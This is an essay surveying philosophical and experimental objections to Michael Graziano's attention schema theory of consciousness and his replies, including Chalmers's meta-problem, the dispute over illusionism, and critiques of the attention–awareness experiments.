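# Objections to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, and his replies

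## What the attention schema theory claims

The attention schema theory is a scientific theory of consciousness developed chiefly by Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University. It concerns subjective experience, which is what it feels like to see a colour, hear a voice or think a thought. Graziano also calls this awareness, and philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness. He starts from the fact that people believe and say they have subjective experience, and asks what information in the brain leads them to believe it, whereas most theorists ask how the brain produces the experience. He proposes that the brain automatically builds a simplified model of attention, one of its own processes, and that people are describing the contents of this model when they describe their experience.

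Graziano spent roughly a decade studying how the brain handles the space around the body and another studying how it controls movement before he turned to consciousness in 2008, according to *In Our Heads*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine (Bernstein, 2016). The earlier work is relevant because the theory's central idea comes from research on limbs. The theory first appeared in a scientific journal in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011), and Graziano expanded it in a book, *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013). *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) set out the version that centres on the control of attention. In a second book, *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), Graziano asks why our brains systematically mislead us into thinking that consciousness has non-physical properties, according to a summary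 in the magazine Prospect.

### Attention and awareness

In ordinary speech, "attention" suggests effort, or looking hard at something. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, says he dislikes the word for that reason. He uses it to mean a mechanical process in which the brain strengthens some signals over others, and the strengthened signals are processed deeply and affect behaviour.

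In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) uses the example of a man called Bob looking at an apple. Signals from the apple compete in Bob's brain with signals from everything else around him. A stimulus can win because it is bright or sudden. Bob's goals can also affect which signals win, so the apple has an advantage if he is hungry. Once the apple's signals win, they suppress the competing signals and have more influence over what Bob remembers, decides and does.

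Attention in this sense doesn't have to be on what the eyes are looking at. Bob can stare at the apple while attending to a cup off to one side, or to a memory of last summer. Attention also comes in degrees, so he can give most of it to one thing and a little to others.

This definition does not mention experience. Graziano and Webb think a brain that only attended to the apple could process its shape and colour accurately and still have no basis for concluding that it was aware of the apple. They illustrate the difference with blindsight, a condition in which patients with brain damage deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but do better than chance when pressed to guess what is there. These patients have lost awareness in the sense that the theory is meant to explain.

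### From an arm to a sentence about an arm

Before discussing consciousness, Graziano asks readers to suppose that Bob shuts his eyes and correctly says that his arm is raised. This requires four things.

Bob loses information at each step between his arm and what he says about it. The arm itself has bones, muscles and proteins. The brain's model of the arm, the arm schema, holds information about the joints, the overall shape, the inertia of the limb and how it will move on a given command. Bob's thoughts, which involve working memory and other higher systems, contain only part of the information in the model, and his speech conveys even less. The arm schema leaves out where individual muscles attach and which proteins make them contract, because the brain can move an arm without this information, so Bob cannot learn these details by introspection.

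Bob did not choose to have an arm schema, and he cannot switch it off. His brain builds it continuously, whether or not he is thinking about his arm. The schema usually matches the arm closely, but it can persist after an amputation, in which case the patient feels a phantom arm.

The model helps the brain control movement. Graziano and Webb point out that if someone's arm is numb and out of sight, the brain lacks a precise model of it, and the person has trouble moving it accurately or even holding it in one place. Engineers design control systems on the same principle, that a controller works better if it has a model of the thing it controls.

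Graziano then adds a case in which the chain breaks, the flow of blood through Bob's brain. Its pattern is complex and constantly changing, and it is as physically real as his arm. Bob can read about it in a book, but he cannot shut his eyes and report on it because, as far as anyone knows, his brain builds no model of its own blood flow that he can access in thought. So the presence of something in the brain does not by itself explain why a person believes in it or talks about it.

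### The same steps for attention

When Bob looks at the apple again, he says that there is an apple and that it is red. His report follows the four steps. The apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light. Bob's visual system compresses that spectrum into one simple property, colour, and combines it with information about shape and position. Higher cognition takes up some of this model, and Bob puts some of that into words.

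Bob also says that he has a subjective experience of the apple and that seeing it feels like something. Graziano treats this as another report, which must have been produced in the same kind of way as the others. The visual model contains only information about the apple, so this report must come from another model, which must also represent something.

According to the theory, this second chain starts with something real, Bob's attention to the apple, which is the physical contest among signals. Next comes the attention schema, the brain's simplified model of that contest. The model describes how attention behaves: whether something seized it or Bob directed it, how widely it is spread, how intense it is, whether a distraction is drawing some of it off, and how it is likely to affect his memory, decisions and movements. Higher cognition gets partial access to this model, as it does to the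 arm schema. Finally, Bob says that he is aware of the apple.

Graziano argues that the brain's model of attention sounds like a description of a soul because it omits the mechanics of attention, which the brain has no more use for than the proteins in the arm. When Bob attends to an apple, his attention schema leaves out the neurons, the competition between signals and the brain areas where it happens. It describes a power somewhere inside him, with no weight, edges or moving parts, that takes hold of the apple, makes it vivid and enables him to react to it. In the 2020 paper Graziano calls this "a magical mental possession". The power does everything that attention does but has no visible means of doing it. Bob has only this description to go on, so he concludes that there is something non-physical in him.

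The colour red is also the brain's simplification of something more complicated, but few people find it ghostly. According to Graziano and Webb, this is because a patch of colour has a definite place, a measurable brightness and often a sharp border, while attention has no such properties for the brain to model.

Bob's full report, "I am aware of the apple", draws on a model of himself for the "I" and on the visual model for the apple. The attention schema supplies only the "am aware of". It supplies the same element when he is aware of a sound, a pain or a memory, while the other models change. The theory is therefore not meant to explain how seeing red differs from feeling pain. Graziano compares the theory to an account of an engine that concentrates on the spark plugs.

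Graziano has two reasons for proposing that the brain models attention. First, awareness as people describe it broadly resembles attention, since both have a target, select a little from a great deal, and affect what a person does. Second, the two usually increase and decrease together, so people often fail to see things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. In laboratory experiments, one occasionally changes without the other, which Graziano thinks is to be expected of a model and the thing it represents.

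In the early version of the theory, the model had a more social purpose. Graziano and Kastner describe Abel watching Bill look at a coffee cup. Knowing what Bill is attending to would help Abel predict what Bill will do next, but Abel has no access to Bill's neurons. Abel's brain therefore builds a much cruder description, in which awareness is located in Bill and directed at the cup. Graziano and Kastner proposed that people apply the same machinery to themselves and so attribute awareness to themselves. Graziano has kept this idea, though his later papers give more weight to the control of one's own attention.

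### Two principles and a hypothesis

Much of this argument would hold even if the brain had no attention schema. In *Consciousness is already solved*, Graziano (2022) reduces this general part to two principles.

The first principle is that information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain. A person can believe, think or claim something only if their brain holds information that represents it, in a form that affects the systems that produce beliefs, thoughts and claims. By this principle, Bob's certainty that he has an experience of the apple depends on information in his brain that describes him as having one.

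The second principle is that the brain's models are never fully accurate or detailed. Graziano compares them to a police sketch. Officers with a pencil drawing of a suspect look for the man it roughly depicts, not for a man whose face consists of grey lines. He argues that scientists should likewise look for a physical process that people's descriptions of their experience roughly depict, without expecting it to have the properties that people ascribe to experience.

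Neither principle mentions attention, and Graziano says that one can accept both and reject his theory. He makes the same distinction in *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, a 2020 reply to Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, who had proposed criteria for judging theories of consciousness. The paper divides his theory into two claims. The first is that an automatic self-model that depicts you as containing consciousness makes you believe you have it. Graziano considers this "a logical certainty" and the essential solution to the problem. The second is that such a self-model evolved because it is useful for modelling attention, and thereby for controlling it. He calls this a specific hypothesis and thinks the evidence increasingly supports it.

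To separate the two, Graziano imagines a machine that has no attention but has a self-model that richly depicts a subtle, non-physical essence inside it. If connected to a device that turns information into English, this machine would claim to be conscious. He also imagines the reverse case, a machine whose model records only where its attention is pointing, which would not make that claim. He uses this second case to answer critics who ask whether a toy network with a model of attention would be conscious.

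The division matters for judging the objections. Experiments showing that awareness had nothing to do with controlling attention would seriously undermine the hypothesis without affecting the supposed certainty. A philosopher could also reject the supposed certainty and still accept every experimental result that Graziano reports.

### The terms of the argument

Critics mostly state their objections in terms taken from the philosopher David Chalmers. His paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems are about how the brain performs some function, and scientists solve them by finding the mechanism. The hard problem is why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to subjective experience at all. Chalmers's list of easy problems includes the focus of attention and the ability to report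 one's mental states, which are the first and last steps in Graziano's account.

*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) named and described the meta-problem, which is the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. Because it concerns what people think and say, Chalmers counts it, strictly speaking, as one of the easy problems. A solution must explain our problem intuitions, the judgements that make consciousness seem puzzling, such as the judgement that consciousness is not physical or that no account of brain function explains it. "I am in pain" is a report about experience, but it is not a problem intuition because it expresses no puzzlement.

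Illusionism is the view that subjective experience, as we ordinarily conceive it, does not exist but only seems to. A realist, in these disputes, holds that subjective experience exists and that a theory has to explain both it and our belief in it. Chalmers, a realist, lists Graziano among the scientists who have held or explored illusionist views, but notes that Graziano had not explicitly endorsed illusionism.

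Graziano's attitude to the label "illusionist" has shifted slightly. In 2020 he did not mind it but preferred to call awareness a caricature of attention, because a caricature depicts something real, while "illusion" suggests that nothing is there. By 2024 he was describing the theory as overtly illusionist, though he uses the word for any theory on which consciousness is not exactly what we think it is.

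*Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) also introduces two easily confused labels, i-consciousness, with "i" for information, and m-consciousness, with "m" for mysterious. I-consciousness is the brain's selection, enhancement and processing of information, and a year later Graziano equated it with attention. M-consciousness is the inner essence that people believe they have. According to the theory, it is the brain's model of i-consciousness. The model is roughly like a city map, which helps people find their way even though the city isn't made of coloured lines.

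The labels help make sense of statements that otherwise look contradictory. Graziano means i-consciousness when he says that consciousness really exists, and m-consciousness when he says that it does not exist as such. Realists object to the second statement.

Their objection begins the first of three disputes, over whether Graziano has explained experience or only the claim to have it. The second is over whether experiments on attention and awareness can test the theory at all. In the third, critics doubt both that attention is the right thing for the brain to model and that a model of it would be enough for experience.

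## Does the theory explain experience, or only the claim to have it?

In 2020 the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* published commentaries on *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, the article in which Graziano and colleagues introduced i-consciousness and m-consciousness. Several commentators objected that people have experiences and do not merely think or say that they have them, a complaint Graziano says he often hears. On this objection, his theory explains how a machine comes to say that it is conscious but leaves open how a brain comes to be conscious. Graziano finds this complaint, or one close to it, in Gennaro's *Some questions about the attention schema theory* (2020) and in a commentary by Masciari and Carruthers, among others.

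### The realists' objection

Lane (2020), in *Somebody is home*, gives a mild version of this objection. He expects believers in the hard problem to dismiss the theory quickly, because attention is a cognitive function and explaining a cognitive function is an easy problem. They can reply that Graziano ignores what he set out to explain. Lane doesn't think consciousness is uniquely hard in this respect, since explaining gravity by the curvature of spacetime also leaves further why-questions open. He himself objects that Graziano offers a choice between a ghostly essence and a false belief, when experience might exist without belonging in the same category as auras and souls.

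Brown and LeDoux (2020), in *Higher-Order Memory Schema and Consciousness Experience*, call this a "fundamental error". They defend a higher-order theory, on which a person has a conscious experience when the brain represents its own lower-level states in the right way. They take phenomenal consciousness to be just experience, and dualism to be an extra claim that a scientist can leave out. They also respond to a remark in the original article that "someone is home" but slightly misled about his or her nature. They argue that if someone is home, then there is subjective experience, and Graziano may have a theory of it after all.

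Part of this disagreement comes from what Graziano means by "non-physical". In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) explains that nobody can push on an experience and measure the reaction force, scratch it to see how hard it is, or put it on a scale. By that standard, anyone who believes in experience believes in something non-physical. Brown and LeDoux can reasonably reject this standard, because they think experience is brain activity, and a pattern of brain activity has no hardness either.

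In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup accuses Graziano of changing the subject. He says Graziano starts with subjective experience but ends up explaining how a creature represents itself as a subject, which engineers can tackle with recursive information processing. Kastrup sees nothing ethereal about the taste of strawberries or a bang on the head. He doubts that his cats ponder their ethereal selves, but he believes they feel pain when he steps on their tails.

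Graziano's view of animals partly answers the cat example. In his 2020 reply to the commentaries, he says any animal that can direct its attention must have some kind of attention schema, and he guesses that most mammals and birds do. A cat could therefore have an attention schema without pondering anything. But the schema gives the cat information about its attention, which does not answer Kastrup's question of why the tail hurts.

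In *Competing models of consciousness*, Rosenthal (2020) challenges the theory's claim that i-consciousness really exists, which might have reassured a realist. He argues that i-consciousness is not a kind of consciousness, because all the information processing involved can happen unconsciously. He adds that even if the conscious states turned out to be exactly those whose contents are available throughout the brain, that availability would still not be a kind of consciousness.

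Graziano replies with a story about someone who lives for years in a house with a picture of it on the wall and never notices what the picture shows. He uses one word for both kinds of consciousness because he thinks one represents the other, as the picture represents the house. This explains his choice of word, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that one kind of consciousness represents the other.

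### Does information about a feeling rule out the feeling?

Graziano's main reply starts by supposing that the realist is right and the brain does have a real consciousness. His two principles imply that people would still claim to have it only because of information in their brains, and that they would describe it inaccurately.

In his 2022 comment, Graziano imagines a critic who insists that they have the feeling because "I can feel it right now". He calls this tautological. He thinks the critic has consulted information in the brain indicating that a feeling is present, and that the presence of this information fully explains the critic's belief.

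In Graziano's own example, Bob says that his arm is raised because his arm schema describes it as raised. But the schema normally describes it that way because the arm is raised. A patient with a phantom limb has the information without the arm, which shows that the information is enough to produce the claim, but not that arms don't exist. Similarly, Bob may well say that he has an experience because of information in his brain, but this leaves open whether an experience helped to put the information there.

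The inaccuracy of the brain's models also doesn't show that explaining Bob's claim to have experience explains the experience itself. Bob can be wrong about many features of his experience and still be right that he has it, just as a crude police sketch can depict a real suspect.

However, other people can look at Bob's arm but not at his experience, so the evidence for the experience comes from his introspection, which Graziano thinks only reads out the model. He adds that an actual feeling would explain nothing, since the information already accounts for what Bob believes and says. This argument from economy is better than the charge of tautology. It would be decisive if realists had proposed experience as a hypothesis to explain what people say. But they regard experience as one of the facts a theory has to explain, and Graziano's principle about information does not show that they are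 wrong to do so.

### Why beliefs do not seem mysterious

The realists discussed so far accept that Graziano explains why people claim to have experience. In his 2018 paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers doubts that Graziano has explained even that, or at least why people find experience puzzling.

Chalmers agrees that an intelligent system needs models of its own states, and that our intuitions that consciousness poses a special problem probably arise from such a model. But he says this is nowhere near a solution, because some self-models produce no puzzlement. For example, he can represent his own belief that Canberra is in Australia. Philosophers are interested in how brains have beliefs, but people rarely feel that such a belief could not possibly be a physical state. A theory therefore has to explain what is special about the model of experience.

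A common suggestion is that we come to think of our experiences as non-physical because introspection doesn't reveal the mechanisms behind them, and so we don't represent them as physical. Chalmers counts Graziano among those who have suggested this and traces the idea to the philosopher David Armstrong, who compared it to a stage illusion in which a sheet covers a woman's head and the audience, failing to see a head, sees a headless woman. Chalmers objects that something more must happen before a thing that doesn't seem physical seems non-physical. When somebody in a crowd blocks our view of a person's head, we don't see a headless person. Similarly, Chalmers may have no idea how the processes on his computer work, but they don't strike him as non-physical.

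Chalmers writes that Graziano "says surprisingly little" to apply his theory to the meta-problem. Graziano did suggest in his 2013 book that there may be no hard problem, because the vividness and ethereal quality of experience may be parts of a descriptive model. But Chalmers says Graziano did not really explain why the model should describe awareness as ethereal.

Chalmers then tries to improve the theory. He imagines a robot looking at a red square. Its causal relation to the square is complicated, but it has little use for the details, so its self-model might represent it as standing in a simple, unanalysable relation of seeing. Our own self-model might likewise represent something complex as a simple relation of awareness, though he doubts that the complex thing is attention. Experience would then seem simple even though the physical facts are not.

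Chalmers finds this promising, but belief is again a problem, because believing is also a complicated relation that the brain could just as sensibly represent as simple. He suggests that what a belief does may be easier to represent, or that the strongest intuitions may need a simple relation combined with a simple quality, such as red, which perception supplies and belief does not. His preferred answer is that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences in a way that we do not seem to be with our beliefs. That answer would still need an account of why we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences.

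He also discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher François Kammerer, which he renames the resistance problem. Most people can accept that colours, as vision presents them, are not really on the surfaces of things, but they find it much harder to accept that their experiences are not really there. If both are simplifications by the brain, the theory needs to explain why people resist the second conclusion more.

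### The puppy and the tap on the shoulder

Graziano answered Chalmers in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, writing that the theory "does not explain how a brain generates a subjective experience". It is an engineering theory, meant to explain how a machine makes certain claims, as an engineer might explain how a car drives. Chalmers had wondered whether awareness, in the theory, is the schema or something the schema refers to. Graziano replied that the theory does not easily settle this and, as an engineering theory, does not need to. The realists have therefore described his aim correctly, but he disagrees with them about whether anyone should pursue a different one.

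To explain why the claims are so convincing, Graziano describes a girl who crawls about barking and says, "I'm a puppy!" Her brain must contain that proposition, but it also contains much that contradicts it, including a model of a human body, the sight of her hands and a memory of eating breakfast with a spoon. Suppose a scientist could give her the body schema of a puppy, alter her vision and memories to match, and delete the information that she is playing a game. She would then believe that she was a puppy. If someone pointed out that puppies don't understand English, she might follow the argument and still feel like a puppy. Graziano thinks that readers whom he convinces about consciousness will be in her position, because argument cannot alter the deeper model.

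The example shows that complete certainty can come from false information, but not that our own certainty is false. An unaltered girl is just as sure that she is a girl, and she is right. The example also doesn't solve the resistance problem. The brain's model of colour is automatic too, and argument can't change it, yet people give up their belief in colours far more easily than their belief in experience.

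Graziano also addresses a question from Kammerer that closely resembles Chalmers's point about the headless woman. The attention schema leaves out neurons and synapses, but it does not represent attention as lacking physical substance. Kammerer therefore asks why people insist that consciousness is non-physical, when they could think of it as something whose weight and size are still unknown.

Graziano answers that physical properties seem irrelevant to consciousness rather than unknown. When someone taps Bob on the shoulder, his brain builds a model of the touch that includes its place, pressure, duration and texture. The model contains nothing about taste, not even the information that taste is absent. Yet Bob doesn't wonder whether the tap was salty, because taste doesn't apply to touch. Graziano argues that the attention schema likewise doesn't assign experience a weight, roughness or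 smell. It does include one physical property, a rough location inside the body, so people get the idea of a ghost that occupies a place but has no other physical features.

This is a good reply to Kammerer's question as Graziano puts it, because it explains how a model that contains no information about weight can still lead people to say, when asked, that experience has no weight. But it doesn't explain why people have the problem intuitions, since they agree that a touch has no taste without concluding that touch is beyond explanation.

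Beliefs show the gap more clearly. Bob's belief that Canberra is in Australia isn't rough, heavy or smelly, and if he had to say where it was, he would say in his head. The belief fits Graziano's description of the ghost about as well as an experience does, yet Bob finds nothing uncanny in it. Graziano does not discuss belief in the 2019 paper, so Chalmers's objection stands.

Graziano could reply that a belief Bob is not thinking about receives no attention, so his brain doesn't need to depict him as aware of it. That would explain why stored beliefs seem ordinary. But Bob can attend to the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and Graziano says that the attention schema then supplies the same element of awareness as it does for an apple. If so, the thought should seem as mysterious as the apple's redness. Chalmers reports that some people do claim to experience thinking, but that this intuition is less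 widespread and less striking than the one about sensory experience.

Graziano could say that the difference comes from the model of the apple. In 2020 he attributed the particular feel of seeing a hamburger to the combination of the visual model and the attention schema, which is close to Chalmers's idea of a simple relation combined with a simple quality. But then the attention schema would no longer explain the sense of mystery by itself. The models of colour, sound and pain would have to explain much of it, and Graziano says his theory does not address what makes experiences different from one another.

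### Would anything be left to explain?

Steven Byrnes's *Book review* of *Rethinking Consciousness* points out that trying to explain the problem intuitions is practical, because the belief in a hard problem is an observable output of the brain and scientists know how to study it. Illusionists typically also think that once we know why we seem to have special non-physical properties, we can dismiss those properties, and that doing so removes the hard problem.

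One can put their argument as a dilemma about what caused Bob to say that he is conscious. If his experience was among the causes, a complete physical account of them already covers it. If it was not, he would have said the same thing without any experience, so his statement is no evidence that he has any.

In his 2024 paper, Graziano develops the second half of this with two arrows. Arrow A, where theorists of consciousness spend most of their time, leads from neurons to a feeling. Arrow B leads from the feeling back to neurons. Without Arrow B, Bob's brain might produce an experience, but the experience would play no part in his claim to have it. Arrow B would require some neurons to detect the feeling itself, as rods and cones detect light. Graziano compares such neurons to Geiger counters and thinks the idea sounds like pseudoscience.

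Brown and LeDoux don't see Arrow B as much of a difficulty. They hold that experience is brain activity, and brain activity affects neurons without a special detector. Graziano insists that the neurons would have to respond to the feeling and not to the physical process that causes it, but this assumes that the two are distinct, which Brown and LeDoux deny.

Chalmers is not a materialist, so he needs another answer, which his paper gives. Scientists can explain human behaviour as a computation without mentioning neurons, even though neurons carry the computation out. Similarly, an account of why Bob says he is conscious might include steps that experience carries out, but never mention experience or explain what it is.

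Chalmers also questions whether a physical account could explain all of Bob's belief, because he thinks beliefs about experience depend partly on experience itself. A physical account can still explain a more limited judgement, such as that Bob has some special property that is hard to explain. A philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, might make that judgement too.

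The comparison with neurons gives the realist a consistent position but gives others little reason to adopt it. Biologists can observe neurons under a microscope, whereas the argument for experience ultimately relies on introspection. Chalmers acknowledges that illusionism is a strong view. He says that its best arguments rest on a solution to the meta-problem that never invokes consciousness, and that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But the attention schema theory does not provide that solution while the case of belief remains open.

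### Illusion or caricature

Some commentators made the opposite complaint, that Graziano was too timid. Susan Blackmore, in *But AST really is illusionism* (2020), argues that an illusion is ordinarily something that is not what it seems, which is how Graziano and his colleagues describe m-consciousness. She notes that his 2019 book called the theory a kind of illusionism but warned that the label would be fatal to it. Graziano reports that Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, two leading illusionist philosophers, also pressed him on this.

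Blackmore dislikes the term i-consciousness as much as Rosenthal does, but for a different reason. She worries that readers will think a person already experiences an apple once information about it is available throughout the brain, before any model of attention is involved. Graziano and his colleagues do not believe this, and she thinks they weakened their position by choosing a term that suggests it.

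Graziano replied that awareness is better called a caricature of attention than an illusion. A caricature simplifies and distorts its subject for a purpose. When Bob says he has an arm, nobody calls the arm an illusion just because his brain's model of it is crude. Graziano holds that Bob's claim to be aware is also based on something real, which is attention.

This reply works better against illusionists than against realists. It gives a reason to avoid the word "illusion", which suggests that the brain has merely made a mistake. But realists never doubted that attention exists. They want to know whether the feel of an experience belongs to attention itself or only to the brain's model of attention, and Graziano's account assigns the ethereal inner feel to the model.

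By 2024 Graziano was distinguishing between kinds of illusionist. He describes hard illusionists as holding that the model of consciousness represents nothing at all. On this view, Bob might have picked up the model from his culture, because everyone around him talks as if they were conscious. Graziano grants that this would fit Bob's behaviour but thinks it unlikely, because evolution would hardly shape brains to use energy modelling something that does not exist, and because almost everyone, in every culture, seems to have a similar model.

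The milder kind requires only that the model be inaccurate. Graziano argues that other theorists could adopt it and keep the brain process they favour. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, say that consciousness occurs where a system's information is integrated. They could instead say that the brain has a rough model of its own integration and that people are describing this model when they talk about experience. He proposes the same change to those who identify consciousness with the global workspace, the set of information that the brain broadcasts widely. He also suggests that integration, the workspace and attention are partial views of one thing, the brain's deep processing of selected information.

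Graziano also says that there are now only two broad classes of explanation for consciousness, "magic and illusionism". Brown and LeDoux are hard to place in either class. They believe in experience, deny that it is anything beyond brain activity, and accept that the brain represents the world imperfectly, so they describe their own view as having elements of weak illusionism. If that makes them illusionists, then an illusionist can hold that experience exists and needs explaining.

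Graziano and a hard illusionist could agree about everything Bob says and why he says it. They would disagree about whether the model represents something real. Graziano holds that it represents attention, and his main evidence is that attention and reported awareness rarely occur without each other.

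## Can the theory be tested?

Experiments can test only one part of Graziano's theory, the hypothesis that the brain models its own attention in order to control it. No experiment could refute the part he considers a logical certainty.

Graziano draws two predictions from the hypothesis. First, awareness should follow attention closely but not perfectly, since a model is usually but not always accurate. Second, the brain should control attention less well without awareness. Graziano and Webb reason that if a person's brain attends to something the person isn't aware of, its model has missed the shift in attention. The brain will then struggle to correct for that shift, as it would struggle to correct the position of a numb arm that someone had pushed aside.

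The hypothesis would be hard to defend if people were regularly aware of things they were not attending to at all, or if the brain controlled attention equally well with and without awareness.

### How closely awareness follows attention

Attention and awareness are clearly related. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

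People can also attend to something without being aware of it. Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020), in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, showed people coloured disks and made the disks harder to see with rings that appeared around them. People judged a disk more accurately when it was the only one of its colour, and less accurately when another disk was. The odd colour had this effect no matter how well the rings hid the disks. Baier and colleagues conclude that this automatic kind of attention is independent of awareness and can come before it.

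Graziano can accept that result, because a model can fail to capture what it represents. The opposite case, awareness without attention, would be a bigger problem for his theory, and both Gennaro and Rosenthal think peripheral vision is an example. When Bob stares at an apple, he seems dimly aware of the surrounding room without attending to it. Graziano answers that Bob is covertly giving the room a little attention.

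That is a fair use of Graziano's definition, but if the only evidence that the room receives some attention is that Bob is aware of it, then no observation could show awareness without attention. Cases of attention without awareness would not refute the theory either, because it already predicts some mismatches, and "closely but not perfectly" does not specify how many would be too many. The first prediction is therefore hard to refute. The second is better because it specifies the direction of the result, and psychologists can measure attention without asking people what they are aware of.

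### Attention to a spot that people cannot see

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested the second prediction on 75 people. On most trials a white spot appeared for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of the point where the person was looking. White rings then appeared on both sides. A ring that closely surrounds a spot and follows it quickly can hide it, an effect called metacontrast masking. People reported seeing the spot on 80 per cent of trials when the rings came about 100 milliseconds after the spot first appeared, and on 30 per cent when they came after 50 milliseconds.

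To measure attention, the researchers added a slightly tilted line to one of the rings and timed people as they judged which way it tilted. People respond faster when the line appears where their attention already is, so the researchers measured how strongly the spot drew attention by how much longer people took when the line was on the opposite side from the spot. The line appeared 165, 270, 380, 485 or 590 milliseconds after the spot.

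The spot attracted attention whether or not people saw it. The overall amount did not differ significantly, but the pattern over time did. The effect stayed roughly level across the five intervals when people were aware of the spot, but fluctuated significantly when they were not. At 270 milliseconds the unseen spot attracted more attention than the seen one, so Webb and colleagues argue that the unseen spot was not simply a weaker signal.

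The experiment used a different group of 15 people for each of the five intervals in the 590 milliseconds, because testing one person at every interval would have taken an estimated seven and a half hours. The fluctuation is therefore a difference between group averages, not a change measured in any one person. But every group did both kinds of trial, so a group of unusual people should have affected both curves.

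Two other experiments in the paper came out as predicted. When something irrelevant attracts attention, attention normally soon leaves it and briefly avoids the place. This avoidance was weaker when people were unaware of what had attracted their attention. Attention also depended more on the spot's contrast with the background when people were unaware of the spot, just as an arm is easier to push around when the brain lacks a good internal model of it. Baier and colleagues' finding fits less well with this last result, since their odd-coloured disks captured attention about equally at every level of visibility. However, they varied colour instead of contrast and used a different task.

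These results could have counted against Graziano's theory but didn't. It is less clear how much they favour his theory over others, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may fit. A supporter of the global workspace theory, for instance, would expect the brain to broadcast information about a seen spot widely and to keep information about an unseen one more local. The systems that steer attention would then have more information about the spot when the person was aware of it, which might make attention steadier without any model of attention. The earlier ring may also have disrupted attention directly, apart from its effect on awareness.

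### Did the scanner detect awareness or attention?

The same method seemed useful for finding the parts of the brain involved in awareness. Webb, Igelström and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention*, scanned about 25 people while they did the task. Again, moving the rings 50 milliseconds earlier made most of the spots invisible. This time the tilted line always appeared 180 milliseconds after the spot.

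At that moment, the seen spot changed response times by 25 milliseconds and the unseen spot by 17. The difference was not significant (p = 0.21), so the researchers treated attention as balanced and attributed the remaining differences in brain activity to awareness. The largest difference was in the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain that is also active when people think about other people's minds. An area in the intraparietal sulcus, which is part of a network that controls attention, showed no significant difference.

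Morales, Mouradi and colleagues, in *Measuring away an attentional confound?* (2017), rejected the claim that attention was equal. Their group included the philosophers Ned Block and David Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. They pointed out that Webb and Graziano's earlier experiment had found different time courses for seen and unseen spots. Measuring at one moment therefore couldn't show that attention was equal, just as a single speed reading of a sports car and a bicycle couldn't show that they are equally fast. The scanner also measures activity over a couple of seconds, so its signal would reflect attention before and after the 180-millisecond mark.

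They added a thought experiment in which the tilted line never appears. There would be no response times to compare, and so no measured difference in attention, but the spots would still attract attention and the brain would still respond to them. The response times show how attention affects the line at one moment, a small part of what attention does in the brain.

Another, simpler problem is that a non-significant result may be as compatible with a large difference as with none. The measured difference was 8 milliseconds, and the reported test implies a standard error of about 6, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −5 to 21 milliseconds. The top of that range is larger than the entire effect of the unseen spot. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data exclude one of that size.

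Graziano (2018), in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, conceded that nobody can equate attention exactly and made three points in reply. The first was that his group had already looked into the problem. Some participants gave more attention to the seen spot and others to the unseen one, and the group found no relation between these differences and activity in the networks concerned. This is the right sort of check, but with about 25 people and a noisy measure of attention for each, it could easily have missed a real relation.

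Second, he pointed out that the study did report how accurately people judged the tilt, which his critics had said it did not. Accuracy was similar in the two conditions. This gives him only limited support, because Webb and colleagues wrote in the earlier paper that accuracy is typically an insensitive measure of attention in easy tasks like this one.

Graziano's third point was that the earlier experiment had already measured the full time course and found a similar average amount of attention with and without awareness. He therefore called the complaint about a single time point "more rhetorical than substantial". He has a point, because for a slow scanner an average over time is more relevant than a single time point. But the evidence that the averages match is again a non-significant difference, this time from the five groups of 15.

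Graziano also thought his critics saw a contradiction in claiming both that awareness helps to control attention and that the two have separate bases in the brain. He compared them to the motor cortex and the arm, which are different things even though they interact constantly. The comparison answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that this experiment separated awareness from attention. His own theory suggests that separating them will be difficult, since any change in awareness should alter how attention behaves.

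The temporoparietal junction may well have a role in awareness, and Graziano cites other evidence for it, such as the severe loss of awareness that can follow damage there. The scans alone can't establish that role, because parts of the region overlap with a network that other researchers associate with attention to conspicuous things. Extra attention to a visible spot might therefore produce activity there too.

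### Beams from the eyes

A second group of experiments concerns how people model attention in others. In *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2018) showed people a picture of an upright paper tube with a man's face to one side, and asked how far the tube could tilt before it fell. If people unconsciously treat gaze as a gentle push, they should think the tube can lean further towards the face than away from it.

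In the first experiment, with 147 people in the analysis, they did so by an average of 0.64 degrees. When the face was blindfolded, the difference was a non-significant 0.15 degrees. A laboratory experiment with 25 people found a difference of 0.67 degrees when the face looked at the tube and no significant effect when it looked away. The effect was also not significant when people believed that the man was looking past the tube at a wall, or that the tube was made of concrete. Nobody guessed the purpose of the experiment, and only about 5 per cent of people in a larger survey said that vision involves something leaving the eyes.

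The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the analysis in a 2019 blog post, *The issue of how to report the statistics*. The researchers had found a significant effect with open eyes and a non-significant one with the blindfold, but had not tested whether the two effects differed. When another blog, Neuroskeptic, raised the same point earlier, Guterstam replied that the researchers had predicted an effect with open eyes and none with the blindfold, and had tested each prediction. Gelman quoted this defence and rejected it, arguing that a hypothesis should be about how people behave in general, not about whether a particular sample reaches significance.

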